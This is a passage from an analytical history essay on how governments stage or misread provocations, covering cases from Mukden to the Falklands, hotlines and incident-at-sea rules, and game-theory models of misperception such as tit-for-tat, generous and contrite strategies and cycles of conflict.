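These cases suggest four questions that outsiders can ask without seeing secret papers. Did preparations for the action begin before the incident? Would meeting the demand end the matter? Do the reasons change when someone answers them? Does the action go far beyond the grievance? The *Trent* affair of 1861 is a useful comparison because Britain had a real complaint.

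| Case | Earlier preparation | Effect of offering redress | Change of reasons | Action compared with grievance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukden | Officers planned the explosion | The advance continued while China appealed to the League | From the railway to Japanese residents, then Manchurian independence | Occupation of Manchuria over a damaged track |
| Gleiwitz | Army ready for 1 September; fake raid ordered three weeks earlier | Germany left Poland almost no time to accept its terms | Little | Invasion of Poland over border incidents |
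| Mainila | Months of demands for territory | The Soviet Union ignored the offer of an inquiry | From shelling to helping a new Finnish government | Invasion of Finland over seven alleged shells |
| Marco Polo Bridge | No known plot | A local apology did not stop either side's reinforcements | From a missing soldier to Chinese conduct in general | Full-scale war over a skirmish |
| Gulf of Tonkin | Draft resolution and list of targets | North Vietnam had no second attack to make amends for | From protecting ships to defending South Vietnam | One day of air strikes, but authority for a war |
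| *Trent* | Legal advice on a similar case | Release of the envoys ended the crisis | None | Demand for the envoys and an apology |

The same questions apply when a government acts against a company, as when US officials labeled the AI developer Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026.

Earlier preparation is the weakest sign of a pretext, because armies plan for wars that their governments hope to avoid. Suppose, using invented figures, that nine in ten governments with a pretext have plans ready, but so do six in ten with an honest complaint. An observer who starts at even odds and then finds plans should raise the chance of a pretext only to 60 per cent. A government's response to an offer of redress is much stronger evidence. If nine in ten governments with a pretext would refuse a full remedy, and only one in ten honest ones would, a refusal raises the chance from 50 to 90 per cent.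 Finland's offer of an inquiry was therefore worth making even if Finnish ministers expected Molotov to refuse, because it gave neutral states better evidence than a denial could.

A refusal can still mislead, because a government with an honest grievance may want a guarantee that the offence won't happen again, and its demand will then look excessive. France's demand of 12 July 1870, which preceded the edited Ems telegram, was partly a request for such a guarantee. A government's stated reasons can also change because different officials are speaking. The Japanese government of 1937 included some people who wanted a settlement and others who wanted a military campaign, so its statements do not reflect a single motive.

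People can also believe their own pretexts. At Mukden, the Lytton commission allowed that some Japanese officers at the scene might have thought they were acting in self-defence. In Washington in 1964, officials who doubted the second attack kept quiet because they knew Johnson disliked uncertainty. Hanyok quotes Ray Cline, then a senior CIA official, as saying his staff had orders to report the facts without commenting on the quality of the evidence. A president who hears only the supporting evidence can sincerely believe an attack happened and still use it to get what he already wanted.

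The other side may see deceit where there was only a mistake. Chiang had good reason to suspect another Mukden in July 1937, but a leader who is sure that he faces a pretext has no reason to offer concessions, which can destroy a remaining chance of settlement. North Vietnam's leaders knew that their boats had attacked nobody on 4 August 1964. They could not see the American radar screens or the mistaken translations, so the obvious explanation for the air strikes was that Johnson had invented an attack to start a war. That autumn they began sending whole regular army regiments into the South.

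## 1962 to 1982: misperception, hotlines and the Falklands

Slow messages alarmed both Washington and Moscow during the Cuban missile crisis, so in 1963 they opened a direct line. Washington and Hanoi had no direct way to compare accounts of what had happened in the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964. In 1972 Washington and Moscow also agreed on rules for their warships and aircraft at sea. But a fast message is little use to a government that misunderstands it. From the late 1960s the American political scientist Robert Jervis studied why governments misunderstand each other so often. In 1982 Argentina and Britain fought over the Falkland Islands after each had misjudged what the other would do.

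### Slow messages in October 1962

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered the navy to stop further weapons from arriving. On 26 October the Soviet leader offered a way out in a private letter, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), suggesting that Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. A messenger took the letter to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., and it reached the White House about eleven and a half hours later, at 9:15 p.m. Washington time. In JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, the historian Serhii Plokhy says that translating, encoding, deciphering and delivering a diplomatic letter could take up to 24 hours.

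Within hours, Khrushchev changed his terms. Plokhy thinks he woke on 27 October to find that the Americans had not invaded, decided that they had lost their nerve, and demanded more. He now also wanted American missiles out of Turkey, and Moscow radio broadcast the demand. Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory offers and could only guess which one counted. The next day Khrushchev announced by radio that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. In *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy (1962) answered the broadcast without waiting for the official text.

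Khrushchev's two letters conflicted because he had changed his mind, and a faster link would have delivered the same two demands. They don't support the claim in Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* that the messages were so slow they almost forced Kennedy to go to war. The two leaders had no channel that was both fast and private. Radio was fast, but it made the demand about Turkey public, and Kennedy would agree to it only in secret.

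### What the hotline could and could not do

The United States proposed a direct link in December 1962, and the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, notes that a similar idea had made no progress in 1958. The two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on 20 June, and the link opened on 30 August. Kennedy (1963) called it a limited but practical step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation.

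Hotline operators sent coded text over a telegraph wire, with a radio circuit as a backup. There was no red telephone like the one in films. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each government could rely on its own translators. The line was for emergencies, and each side promised to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), US officials wanted to keep it for military crises that moved too fast for normal consultation.

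In June 1967, during Israel's war with Soviet-backed Arab states, the US and Soviet governments exchanged twenty messages. President Johnson assured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he too wanted the Israelis to stop. Kosygin replied on 10 June that Johnson was wrong to think Israel had halted in Syria, and warned of Soviet military action that might lead to a clash between their countries. Johnson sent the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. The crisis eased partly because Israel had by then taken the ground it wanted.

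The hotline's speed gave Kosygin no extra reason to trust Johnson's reassurance, and both leaders could also use it to send threats. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger sent Moscow a hotline message "to keep up the pressure". Leaders also had to choose to use the line, and neither Johnson nor Kosygin did in the tense weeks before the 1967 war. Miller adds that a direct exchange between leaders can leave out officials who know more than the leaders do, and that speed and clarity can make it harder to back down. In the *Trent* affair, Lincoln benefited from a month's delay and some tactful wording. Other rivals have still copied the hotline, and in September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for incidents involving AI.

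### Rules for encounters at sea

Most of the dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces began far below the level of heads of government. In the 1960s their ships bumped each other, and pilots flew low over ships or practised attacks on them. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew close past an American aircraft carrier several times, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes the episode as part of nearly a decade of such incidents.

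The US navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. It required ships to keep a safe distance and stay out of the way of carriers launching aircraft. It also banned mock attacks and shining lights on another ship's bridge. The two sides agreed to report incidents through naval attachés, give several days' notice of dangerous activities and meet every year to discuss problems, according to FAS. In 1973 they extended the ban on mock attacks to cover merchant ships.

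Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also describes a substantial fall over the first decade. In October 1973, during another Arab-Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them. Relations between the two countries were improving in 1972, which may explain some of this. But relations had been bad for years by 1985, when the US navy secretary said incidents were still far below the level of the 1960s.

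The annual reviews, held away from the press, probably helped because officers could treat a dangerous manoeuvre as bad seamanship instead of a test of national resolve. An American diplomat quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute remembered a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and promising to punish him. A minister would have found that much harder to say in public.

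The agreement covered only the two navies and their aircraft on the high seas. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. Pedrozo argues that a similar agreement would do little for the United States and China, because Chinese civilian agencies were responsible for most of the harassment of American ships between 2005 and 2009. In March 2009 Chinese government vessels directed two cargo ships to obstruct an American surveillance ship. The two countries also disagreed whether that ship had a right to be there. Agreed rules work best when both sides accept each other's presence and want to avoid a collision.

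### Signals and evidence that is hard to fake

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal, such as a promise or a diplomatic note, gets its meaning from convention, and a government can send it whether or not it is true. An index is evidence that observers think a government could not easily fake, because they believe it is closely connected to the government's capabilities or intentions. The number of warships in a harbour is an index of naval strength. A private telegram that a rival intercepts may be an index of intentions.

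Observers trust indices because governments often reveal them without meaning to, but indices can still mislead. A government that knows what its rival is watching can stage the evidence, as Japanese officers did at Mukden, and one that isn't thinking about its rival may mislead it by accident, as Britain did before the Falklands War.

Honest signals can also fail because the recipient is looking for something else. Jervis describes a speech President William McKinley gave shortly before the Spanish-American War of 1898. McKinley thought he had clearly warned Spain that the United States might intervene in Cuba. Spanish leaders were more worried about American aid to Cuban rebels, so they studied the passages that seemed relevant to that aid and overlooked the warning.

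### Why governments see too much hostility

Jervis thought that governments sometimes underestimate a rival's hostility but more often overestimate it. One reason is that leaders with peaceful aims assume everyone can see that their aims are peaceful. In 1950 American troops advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border. The US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, saw no danger that China would intervene in self-defence, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. When China did intervene, American leaders had already ruled out fear as a motive, so they took the intervention as proof of unremitting hostility.

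Threats also attract more attention than restraint. Few American leaders, for example, drew conclusions from the Soviet decision to withdraw troops from Finland after the Second World War. Sometimes one side thinks it is cooperating while the other sees a threat. In 1973 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Richard Nixon that the situation in the Middle East could not continue. He may have thought he was giving the warning that a recent agreement required. The Americans took it as a threat, and when war broke out that autumn they complained that Moscow had failed to warn them.

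In *What Were They Thinking?*, Van Evera lists related errors that Jervis described in 1968. Governments tend to exaggerate how centralised and coordinated their rivals are. They also credit a rival's good behaviour to their own influence, but blame its bad behaviour on the rival's character. North Vietnamese commanders made the first of these errors in 1964, when they connected the commando raids with the American destroyer offshore.

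A leader who thinks a rival is probably aggressive, and turns out to be wrong, may still have made a reasonable estimate from the evidence. Jervis adds that historians often cannot establish what a state intended even when they can read all its papers.

### Spirals and deterrence

Suppose a rival moves warships towards a disputed coast. In the deterrence model, the rival is aggressive and thinks nobody will resist, so a concession would encourage it and the right response is a threat. In the spiral model, the rival is frightened, so a threat would confirm its fears and the right response is reassurance. Jervis points out that people who argue over the two models mostly disagree about what the rival wants.

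A simple calculation shows how two frightened governments can end up threatening each other. Suppose threatening a frightened rival does 30 units of harm, because it arms in response, while reassuring an aggressive one does 60. A government that sees a 40 per cent chance that its rival is aggressive expects 18 units of harm from a threat and 24 from reassurance, so it makes the threat, although it thinks the rival is probably only frightened. If the rival reasons the same way, each now has new evidence that the other is aggressive. Researchers have since built formal models of such exchanges.

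Leaders who think their own aims are obvious underestimate the harm threats do. Richard Perle, a former US assistant secretary of defence, argued that an American arms build-up would be worthwhile if the Soviet Union was aggressive, and would only waste money if it was not. He left out the possibility that the build-up would itself make the Soviet Union more hostile. In the example, this is like setting the loss from threatening a frightened rival at 5 instead of 30. Threats then look better whenever the chance that the rival is aggressive is above one in thirteen.

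Some evidence can help a government decide which kind of rival it faces.

| Evidence | Suggests a frightened rival | Suggests an aggressive rival |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a small concession that can be reversed | It offers something similar | It keeps the gain and asks for more |
| An earlier chance to gain something cheaply | It held back | It took the chance |
| Timing of its military steps | They follow the government's own | They begin without any such step |
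| Its private messages | Leaders discuss how to avoid an attack | Leaders discuss what they could gain |

None of these tests is conclusive. An aggressive rival may return a small concession to hide its plans, and a frightened one may seize territory because it expects an attack. A series of threats and counter-threats proves even less, because it may reveal a conflict that already existed. Jervis gives the example of Japan and the United States in the 1930s. Tension rose at each step, but Japan was willing to risk defeat to dominate China, and the United States was willing to fight to prevent it.

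Governments have sometimes asked a rival what it wants, as the United States asked Stalin after the Second World War, but an aggressive leader can lie. Since uncertainty about the rival's intentions will remain, Jervis recommends policies that would not be disastrous if the government has misjudged them. He suggests combining a credible threat to fight with a credible willingness to consider the other side's interests, but admits that nobody has fully worked out how to do this.

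### When a misperception causes a war

Leaders hold many false beliefs before a war, and some of them make no difference. In *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983), the political scientist Jack Levy examined when a war can be blamed on a false belief. The belief must have influenced the decision to fight, and a correct belief would have led to a different decision. Levy also drew attention to mistakes about third countries, since a government may start a war only because it expects them to stay out.

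The last condition is the hardest to meet. British and French leaders badly misread Hitler in the 1930s, but Jervis argues that if they had understood him, they would have fought him sooner, when they had the advantage. Understanding him would have changed when the war began and how it went, but not prevented it.

### What Argentina and Britain saw before 1982

Britain had governed the Falkland Islands, about 480 kilometres off the Argentine coast, since 1833. Argentina claimed the islands, which it calls the Malvinas, but the roughly 1,800 islanders wanted to remain British. In 1980 a British minister suggested giving Argentina sovereignty and leasing the islands back, but MPs attacked the idea and the government dropped it. That left Britain with little to offer Argentina, and it kept only about 40 marines on the islands.

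In 1976 Argentina set up a post on Southern Thule, an uninhabited British island in the South Atlantic, and Britain only protested. In June 1981 the British government announced it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its only naval ship regularly stationed in the area, to save about £2 million a year. A new nationality law also denied full British citizenship to many Falkland Islanders. Ministers still said they would respect the islanders' wishes, but Argentine officials paid more attention to the cuts.

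In Jervis's terms, they trusted an index over a signal. The decision about the *Endurance* looked convincing because British ministers had not made it to influence Argentina. But it showed only that defence officials did not want to pay for the ship in peacetime, and was a poor guide to what the cabinet would do after an invasion. Britain had taken a stronger step in 1977, when it secretly sent a submarine and two frigates to the South Atlantic. A committee of Privy Counsellors under Lord Franks reviewed the government's conduct after the war and found no evidence that Argentina ever learned of the deployment. If Argentina did not know about it, the deployment could not have deterred an invasion.

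The British misjudged Argentina too. Officials expected it to increase the pressure in stages, perhaps by cutting the islands' air service and fuel supplies before using force. Earlier Argentine threats had come to nothing, so officials discounted new ones, as British ministers had discounted American threats in 1812. On 1 March 1982, after disappointing talks, Argentina said it would choose other means if negotiations failed. When a telegram reported this, the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, wrote on it that Britain must make contingency plans, but her officials still thought they had months.

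### The scrap-metal party

An Argentine businessman, Constantino Davidoff, had a contract to dismantle old whaling stations on South Georgia, a British island about 1,300 kilometres from the Falklands. On 19 March 1982 his workers landed there from an Argentine naval transport. They had not reported to the British base for permission, and someone raised an Argentine flag.

| Date | What happened | What the other side thought |
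|---|---|---|
| 21 March | *Endurance* left the Falklands with about 20 marines to remove the workers | Argentine leaders suspected an excuse to strengthen British forces |
| 25 March | Argentine marines landed at the whaling station to protect the workers | British officials saw pressure and kept looking for a diplomatic solution |
| 26 March | The junta, the three military commanders who ruled Argentina, decided to invade the Falklands | London did not know |
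| 29 March | Britain ordered a nuclear submarine south | The invasion fleet had sailed the day before |
| 1 April | President Ronald Reagan telephoned the Argentine president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, at Thatcher's request | Galtieri said it was too late |

Argentine troops landed in the Falklands on 2 April 1982. Reagan's call connected within minutes once Galtieri agreed to speak to him, but it came a week after the junta had decided to invade.

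Britain could hardly have sent a submarine in time. HMS *Spartan* left Gibraltar on 1 April and reached the islands on 12 April, a journey of 11 days. It would have had to leave by 17 March, two days before the scrap workers landed, to arrive before the Argentine fleet sailed, and by 22 March to arrive before the invasion. On 22 March, Britain was still dealing with a few dozen workers who had raised a flag.

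A public warning could have reached Buenos Aires much sooner. But if Britain had announced that it was sending a submarine, the junta would have had 11 days to invade before the submarine arrived. Powell describes this kind of commitment problem. A warning that Britain would retake the islands would not have created that deadline, but Argentine leaders would have needed a reason to believe it.

### Did misperception cause the war?

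The junta was certainly wrong in its main belief, that Britain would protest and then negotiate while the United States stayed neutral. Britain sent a naval task force on 5 April, and the United States openly supported Britain from the end of the month. By the time Argentine forces in the Falklands surrendered on 14 June, 649 Argentines, 255 British servicemen and three islanders had died.

There is good evidence that this mistake influenced the decision. The landing force had orders to avoid killing British troops, and Argentina planned to bring most of the soldiers home soon afterwards. It had received only five of the air-launched anti-ship missiles it had ordered from France, and a government expecting a naval war would probably have waited for the rest. Galtieri said during the war that he had thought a British military response very unlikely. He had reason to appear unlucky rather than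 reckless, but the preparations support his account.

The mistake was also understandable. In a motion recorded in Hansard, the opposition complained that neither the British cabinet nor its defence committee had discussed the Falklands in the fifteen months before the invasion. The opposition had an interest in making the government look careless, but Argentine leaders had seen much the same lack of attention. They did not foresee how much the invasion itself would change British priorities.

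Jervis's discussion of losses helps explain that change. Most people would take a certain gain of $10 over a 20 per cent chance of gaining $55. But when facing a certain loss of $10, they tend to prefer a 20 per cent chance of losing $55, because they might lose nothing. A government that has just lost territory may therefore take unusual risks to recover it. Britain had considered handing over the islands in 1980, yet fought for them in 1982. Thatcher also might not have survived in office if she had accepted the loss.

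Misperception explains the invasion better than the refusal to leave. If the junta had known that Britain would fight, it would probably not have invaded that April. But it still refused to withdraw once the task force was on its way, even though the United Nations Security Council had demanded withdrawal and the United States was offering to mediate. By then Galtieri, like Madison in August 1812, could not easily reverse his decision, because crowds in Buenos Aires were celebrating the invasion.

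### Had the junta already decided to invade?

The rival explanation is that the junta had planned to take the islands anyway and used the scrap-metal dispute as a pretext. In December 1981 Admiral Jorge Anaya, the head of the navy, ordered his staff to plan an invasion. In January the junta set up a group to develop the plan in case negotiations failed. The navy had also considered using Davidoff's contract to put marines on South Georgia, and accounts differ on whether it had abandoned that idea. The government was unpopular and the economy was in trouble, so a military success would have been attractive.

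The plan set no date, but the junta had told its planners to prepare for the middle of May at the earliest. If the South Georgia landing was a deliberate pretext, it came at a bad time for Argentina, because conscripts were only beginning their training and *Endurance* was still in the area. The junta seems to have brought the invasion forward because it expected the dispute to draw British forces south. Franks's Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded that the British government could not have foreseen an invasion on 2 April, but criticised the decision to withdraw *Endurance*.

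The earlier planning weakens the claim that the dispute over the scrap workers caused the war by itself, but it does not rule out misperception, because the plan depended on Britain not fighting. Without the dispute, Argentina might well have invaded later in 1982, when winter would have made a British counter-attack harder and *Endurance* might already have gone. Britain had also agreed to sell one of its two working aircraft carriers to Australia. A later invasion might have left Britain unable to retake the islands. By making the junta act early, the dispute may have led to a war that Argentina lost instead of a successful occupation.

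## 1980 to 2025: models of misread moves

Argentina and Britain went to war within weeks of misjudging each other. Misreadings can also do harm slowly, when rivals deal with each other for years and each responds to what it thinks the other last did. Since about 1980, researchers have studied this with simple games played repeatedly. The games leave out most of the detail in a diplomatic history, but they let researchers trace the effects of a single mistake and measure the harm it does.

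### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For rival states, cooperating might mean leaving a disputed hill empty, and defecting occupying it. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two players who meet only once should both defect, although each would earn more if both cooperated.

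Players who expect to meet again can reward cooperation and punish defection. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament in which every program played every other hundreds of times. The highest scorer, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It also won a second tournament, although all 63 entrants had seen the results of the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod thought it did well because it never defected first, punished defection at once, forgave quickly and was easy to predict.

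### What one misread move does

The programs in those tournaments saw each other's moves correctly. Suppose instead that A and B both play tit-for-tat and B makes one mistake.

| Round | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | B misreads A's move as a defection |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | B punishes a defection that never happened |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | A punishes B; B copies A's cooperation in round 2 |
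| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | B punishes A; A copies B's cooperation in round 3 |

The players now take turns to defect and average 2.5 points each. Geritz (2011) points out in *Evolution and the Theory of Games* that this goes on until somebody makes another mistake, which may help or do more harm. If A misreads B's defection in round 4 as cooperation, both cooperate in round 5. If B instead misreads A's cooperation as defection, both defect until another mistake.

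Suppose the players have the same small chance of misreading any move, in either direction. Whether both are cooperating or both are defecting, a misreading by either one starts the alternating defections. During the alternation, one player's misreading would restore cooperation and the other's would lead to mutual defection. In the long run the players therefore spend a quarter of their time cooperating, a quarter defecting and half alternating. They average ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 + ½ × 2.5 = 2.25 points, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

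Making mistakes rarer does not raise this long-run average, because the players then wait longer for the mistake that ends a feud. If they only ever mistook cooperation for defection, the average would be even lower, at 1 point a round, because both would eventually defect for good. Jervis thought governments more often see too much hostility than too little, so the lower figure may be the better warning.

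### Forgiving some defections

Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but it forgives some defections at random. With these payoffs, it forgives one defection in three. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, trace the rule to work by Molander in 1985 and by Nowak and Sigmund in 1992.

The limit on forgiveness depends on what a rival could gain by cheating. Let g be the chance that the generous player forgives a defection. A rival that defects once gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If it then goes back to cooperating, the generous player punishes it with probability 1 − g, and the punishment leaves it with 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. Defecting once therefore loses more than it gains on average if 3(1 − g) is more than 2, so g must be below 1/3. A rival that defected in every round would average 5g + (1 −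 g), or 1 + 4g. Occasional cheating sets the limit because this average stays below 3 until g reaches 1/2.

A misreading now does much less damage. It leads to a first retaliation with probability 2/3, a second with probability 4/9, and so on, which adds up to two retaliations on average. If misreadings are rare, both players average close to 3 points.

The forgiveness has to be unpredictable, since a rival that knew which defections would go unpunished would commit those. The limit of 1/3 assumes that the rivalry never ends. If each round has only a four-in-five chance of being followed by another, the expected punishment shrinks and the limit falls to 1/6.

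### Accepting punishment

Contrite tit-for-tat takes account of who was at fault. A player loses its good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. The contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not. If A means to cooperate but defects by accident, B punishes A in the next round, while A cooperates because it has lost its good standing. Both are then in good standing, so they return to cooperation after a single retaliation.

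The *Trent* affair followed a similar course, with Wilkes's unauthorised seizure as the accident and the release of the envoys as the contrite move.

Contrition fails when one player misreads the other's move. If B wrongly thinks A has defected, B punishes A and believes this is justified. A knows it did nothing wrong, so it sees an unprovoked attack and punishes B. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the two then trade defections just as ordinary tit-for-tat players do. After the supposed second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, neither government thought it was in the wrong, so neither had a reason to be contrite.

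Another rule, called Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different ones. The table compares what happens when both players use the same rule and how each rule scores against a rival that always defects.

| Rule | After an accidental defection | After a misreading | Points per round against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | They alternate until the next mistake | They alternate until the next mistake | 1 |
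| Generous, forgiving one in three | Two retaliations on average | Two retaliations on average | 0.67 |
| Contrite | One retaliation | They alternate until the next mistake | 1 |
| Pavlov | One round of mutual defection | One player defects, then both do for one round | 0.5 |

Generosity works against both kinds of mistake because nobody has to know a mistake was made. Contrition is quicker and harder to exploit, but it requires the player at fault to know it made the mistake. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the rules when players sometimes made unintended moves. The generous rule was very effective against players that had not adapted to such errors. The contrite rule did better once the others had adapted, and Pavlov did well only in some conditions. Because the paper studied accidental acts, its result is not evidence that contrition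 would help a government whose rival has misread it.

### An apology that arrives late

Suppose A and B play ordinary tit-for-tat, and A defects by accident in round 1 and sends B an apology. Once B has read it, B excuses the accident and any later defections by A that the accident caused. If the apology arrives before round 2, neither player retaliates.

If it arrives two rounds late, just before round 4, B has already retaliated in round 2 and A has retaliated for that in round 3. B excuses A's latest defection, and both cooperate from round 4 onwards. The delay has caused two extra retaliations. Each lowers the pair's combined score by one point, because a round yields 5 points in total when only one player defects and 6 when both cooperate.

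A third round of delay would add two more retaliations. B would retaliate in round 4, and A would answer in round 5 because B has not apologised to A. A late apology also has to cover more offences. If B accepted the apology only for the accident in round 1, B would still punish A in round 4 for what A did in round 3. Similarly, the repeal of the Orders in Council dealt with the original complaint but not with the war that had begun in the meantime.

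B also has to decide whether to believe the apology. If B accepted every one, A could defect in every round, apologise each time and collect 5 points. As in Fearon's account of bluffing, an apology is more credible if A loses something by making it. B could safely accept any apology that required A to give up more than 2 points, because A would then gain nothing by defecting on purpose. Paying compensation or handing back prisoners could impose such a loss.

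### Conflicts that end without a winner

Tit-for-tat players escape a feud only by luck, but many real feuds end because somebody tries peace again. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) explains this with a model in which leaders consider what they can infer from a hostile act. Two groups take turns, and on each turn a new leader responds to the other group's last act, then makes a new move towards that group. The main assumptions are as follows.

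- Ordinary groups want peace if they expect peace and want to fight only if they expect a fight.
- There is some chance that a group is aggressive and always fights.
- Leaders sometimes misread a peaceful act as hostile, but never a hostile act as peaceful.
- A leader sees only the other group's latest act and does not know how any conflict began.

The first assumption departs from the prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, both groups in their model would always defect.

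A leader who sees a hostile act has two explanations for it. The other group may be aggressive, or somebody may have misread a peaceful act earlier and the groups may have been retaliating ever since. Let π be the chance of misreading a peaceful act. After t turns, two ordinary groups have fallen into conflict with probability 1 − (1 − π)^t, which rises with every turn. If μ is the initial chance that the other group is aggressive, a leader who sees hostility on turn t should put that chance at

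μ / [μ + (1 − μ)(1 − (1 − π)^t)].

This estimate starts high and falls towards μ. Early in the relationship, a misreading is unlikely to have happened yet, so hostility is strong evidence of aggression and the leader fights. Later, so many ordinary groups would be fighting by mistake that hostility is only weak evidence of aggression, and at that point the leader makes a peaceful move despite it. If the other group is ordinary and reads the move correctly, peace returns and lasts until the next misreading.

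To see how long this takes, suppose mutual peace is worth 3, mutual fighting 1, attacking a peaceful rival 2, and being peaceful alone 0. A peaceful move is then the better choice if the chance that the rival is aggressive is below about two-thirds. Suppose also that this chance starts at 10 per cent and that leaders misread one peaceful act in a hundred. A hostile act on the first turn raises the leader's estimate to 92 per cent. By the sixth turn, the same evidence supports an estimate of only about 65 per cent, so the leader tries peace.

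| Initial chance that the rival is aggressive | Chance of misreading a peaceful act | Turns from one fresh start to the next | Share of turns on which ordinary groups see hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 6 | 3.4% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 58 | 2.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 6 | 0.35% |

In the first two rows, making misreadings ten times rarer hardly reduces the conflict. When misreadings are rare, leaders take an apparently hostile act more seriously and wait much longer before they test it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the share of time in conflict does not fall to zero as misreadings become very rare, unless the initial suspicion also disappears.

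The fresh starts come at regular intervals because leaders are assumed to know how long the relationship has lasted. If they don't, they try peace at random moments. Leaders who remember several past acts, or a limited number of old grievances, also keep making fresh starts, though not at regular intervals.

### When both sides know about the misreading

Memory matters less than whether a group can tell that its rival has misread it. In a later survey, *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) first suppose that both groups can see every misreading. An ordinary group then understands why its rival has become hostile, and can keep making peaceful moves until the rival reads one correctly. Two ordinary groups eventually settle into peace.

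Perfect memory can make conflict worse when misreadings are private. A group that doesn't know its rival has misread it will mistake the rival's response for aggression. If misreadings are rare enough, a single one at the start can trap two ordinary groups in permanent conflict. Groups with short memories do better in this case because they cannot rule out that the conflict started by accident.

This suggests a use for meetings like the annual American and Soviet naval reviews, where each side could learn how the other had understood a manoeuvre. It also suggests that if mediators only make misreadings rarer, conflicts will start less often but last longer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that a leader can sometimes choose a gesture that is hard to misread. Their example is Nelson Mandela, who at the 1995 World Cup wore the jersey of South Africa's rugby team, which many people associated with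 white rule.

Better information also helps when one side would gain from an unpunished attack. A defender who often mistakes peaceful acts for attacks has less reason to punish an apparent attack, which makes attacking more attractive. In the survey's model of deterrence, more misreading leads to more attacks and more retaliation.

### How well the models fit

Some evidence supports the basic mechanism. *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Evans and Sesmero, reports a laboratory experiment in which payoffs were partly random, so players could not be sure what the other had done. Players cooperated less, apparently because they misread each other's moves. The experiment does not show how often governments make the same error, or whether they have better ways to correct it.

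The historical cases are harder to use as tests. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from 1851 and agreed to share power in 1957. They stress that hard-liners negotiated the agreement, which suggests that the leaders had not become more peaceful by temperament. But the two parties also shared an opponent, the general who had seized power in 1953, and that could explain the agreement even if neither party had changed its beliefs about the other.

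War also changes the players, whereas in these games the same two players meet again with the same payoffs. The First World War destroyed Austria-Hungary, so it had no later round in which to try a generous strategy. Even a smaller war can shift power enough to create the commitment problem Powell describes. Models of repeated play therefore suit ship seizures, border incidents and trade restrictions better than decisions to invade.

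Real leaders don't follow fixed rules either. When American leaders chose not to retaliate over Cuba in 1962, they were thinking about what would happen next, not acting on a random draw. Leaders can also send an envoy to ask what happened. The leaders in *Cycles of Conflict* are closer to real ones because they reason from evidence, but they remember too little. In 1914 ministers knew who had retreated in 1909. Short memory is a better assumption for two communities that disagree about who started a feud than for two foreign ministries with archives.

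Forgiveness also works only if the rival's move is correctly judged to be a mistake. Boerlijst and colleagues report that generous tit-for-tat does very poorly in a population of defectors. The officers who staged the explosion at Mukden would have treated Chinese restraint as an opportunity. Tit-for-tat's success also depends heavily on its opponents. It finished fourteenth out of fifty in a later tournament closely modelled on Axelrod's.

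A government that cannot tell a mistake from a test can still limit its risk by overlooking incidents that would do little harm if deliberate, and asking for an explanation or compensation before overlooking larger ones. The one-in-three limit should not guide that choice, because it depends entirely on the payoffs. If defecting against a cooperator brought 4 points instead of 5, the same calculation would allow a player to forgive up to two defections in three.

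## 1994 to 2025: tests of what backing down costs

In a repeated game, a player who forgives a defection loses only a few points. A leader who has publicly threatened to punish the defection may also lose support at home by letting it pass, a penalty called the audience cost. Since 1994, political scientists have argued about how large this cost is and whether it has ever decided a real crisis.

### A contest in front of two publics

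Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance. Each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

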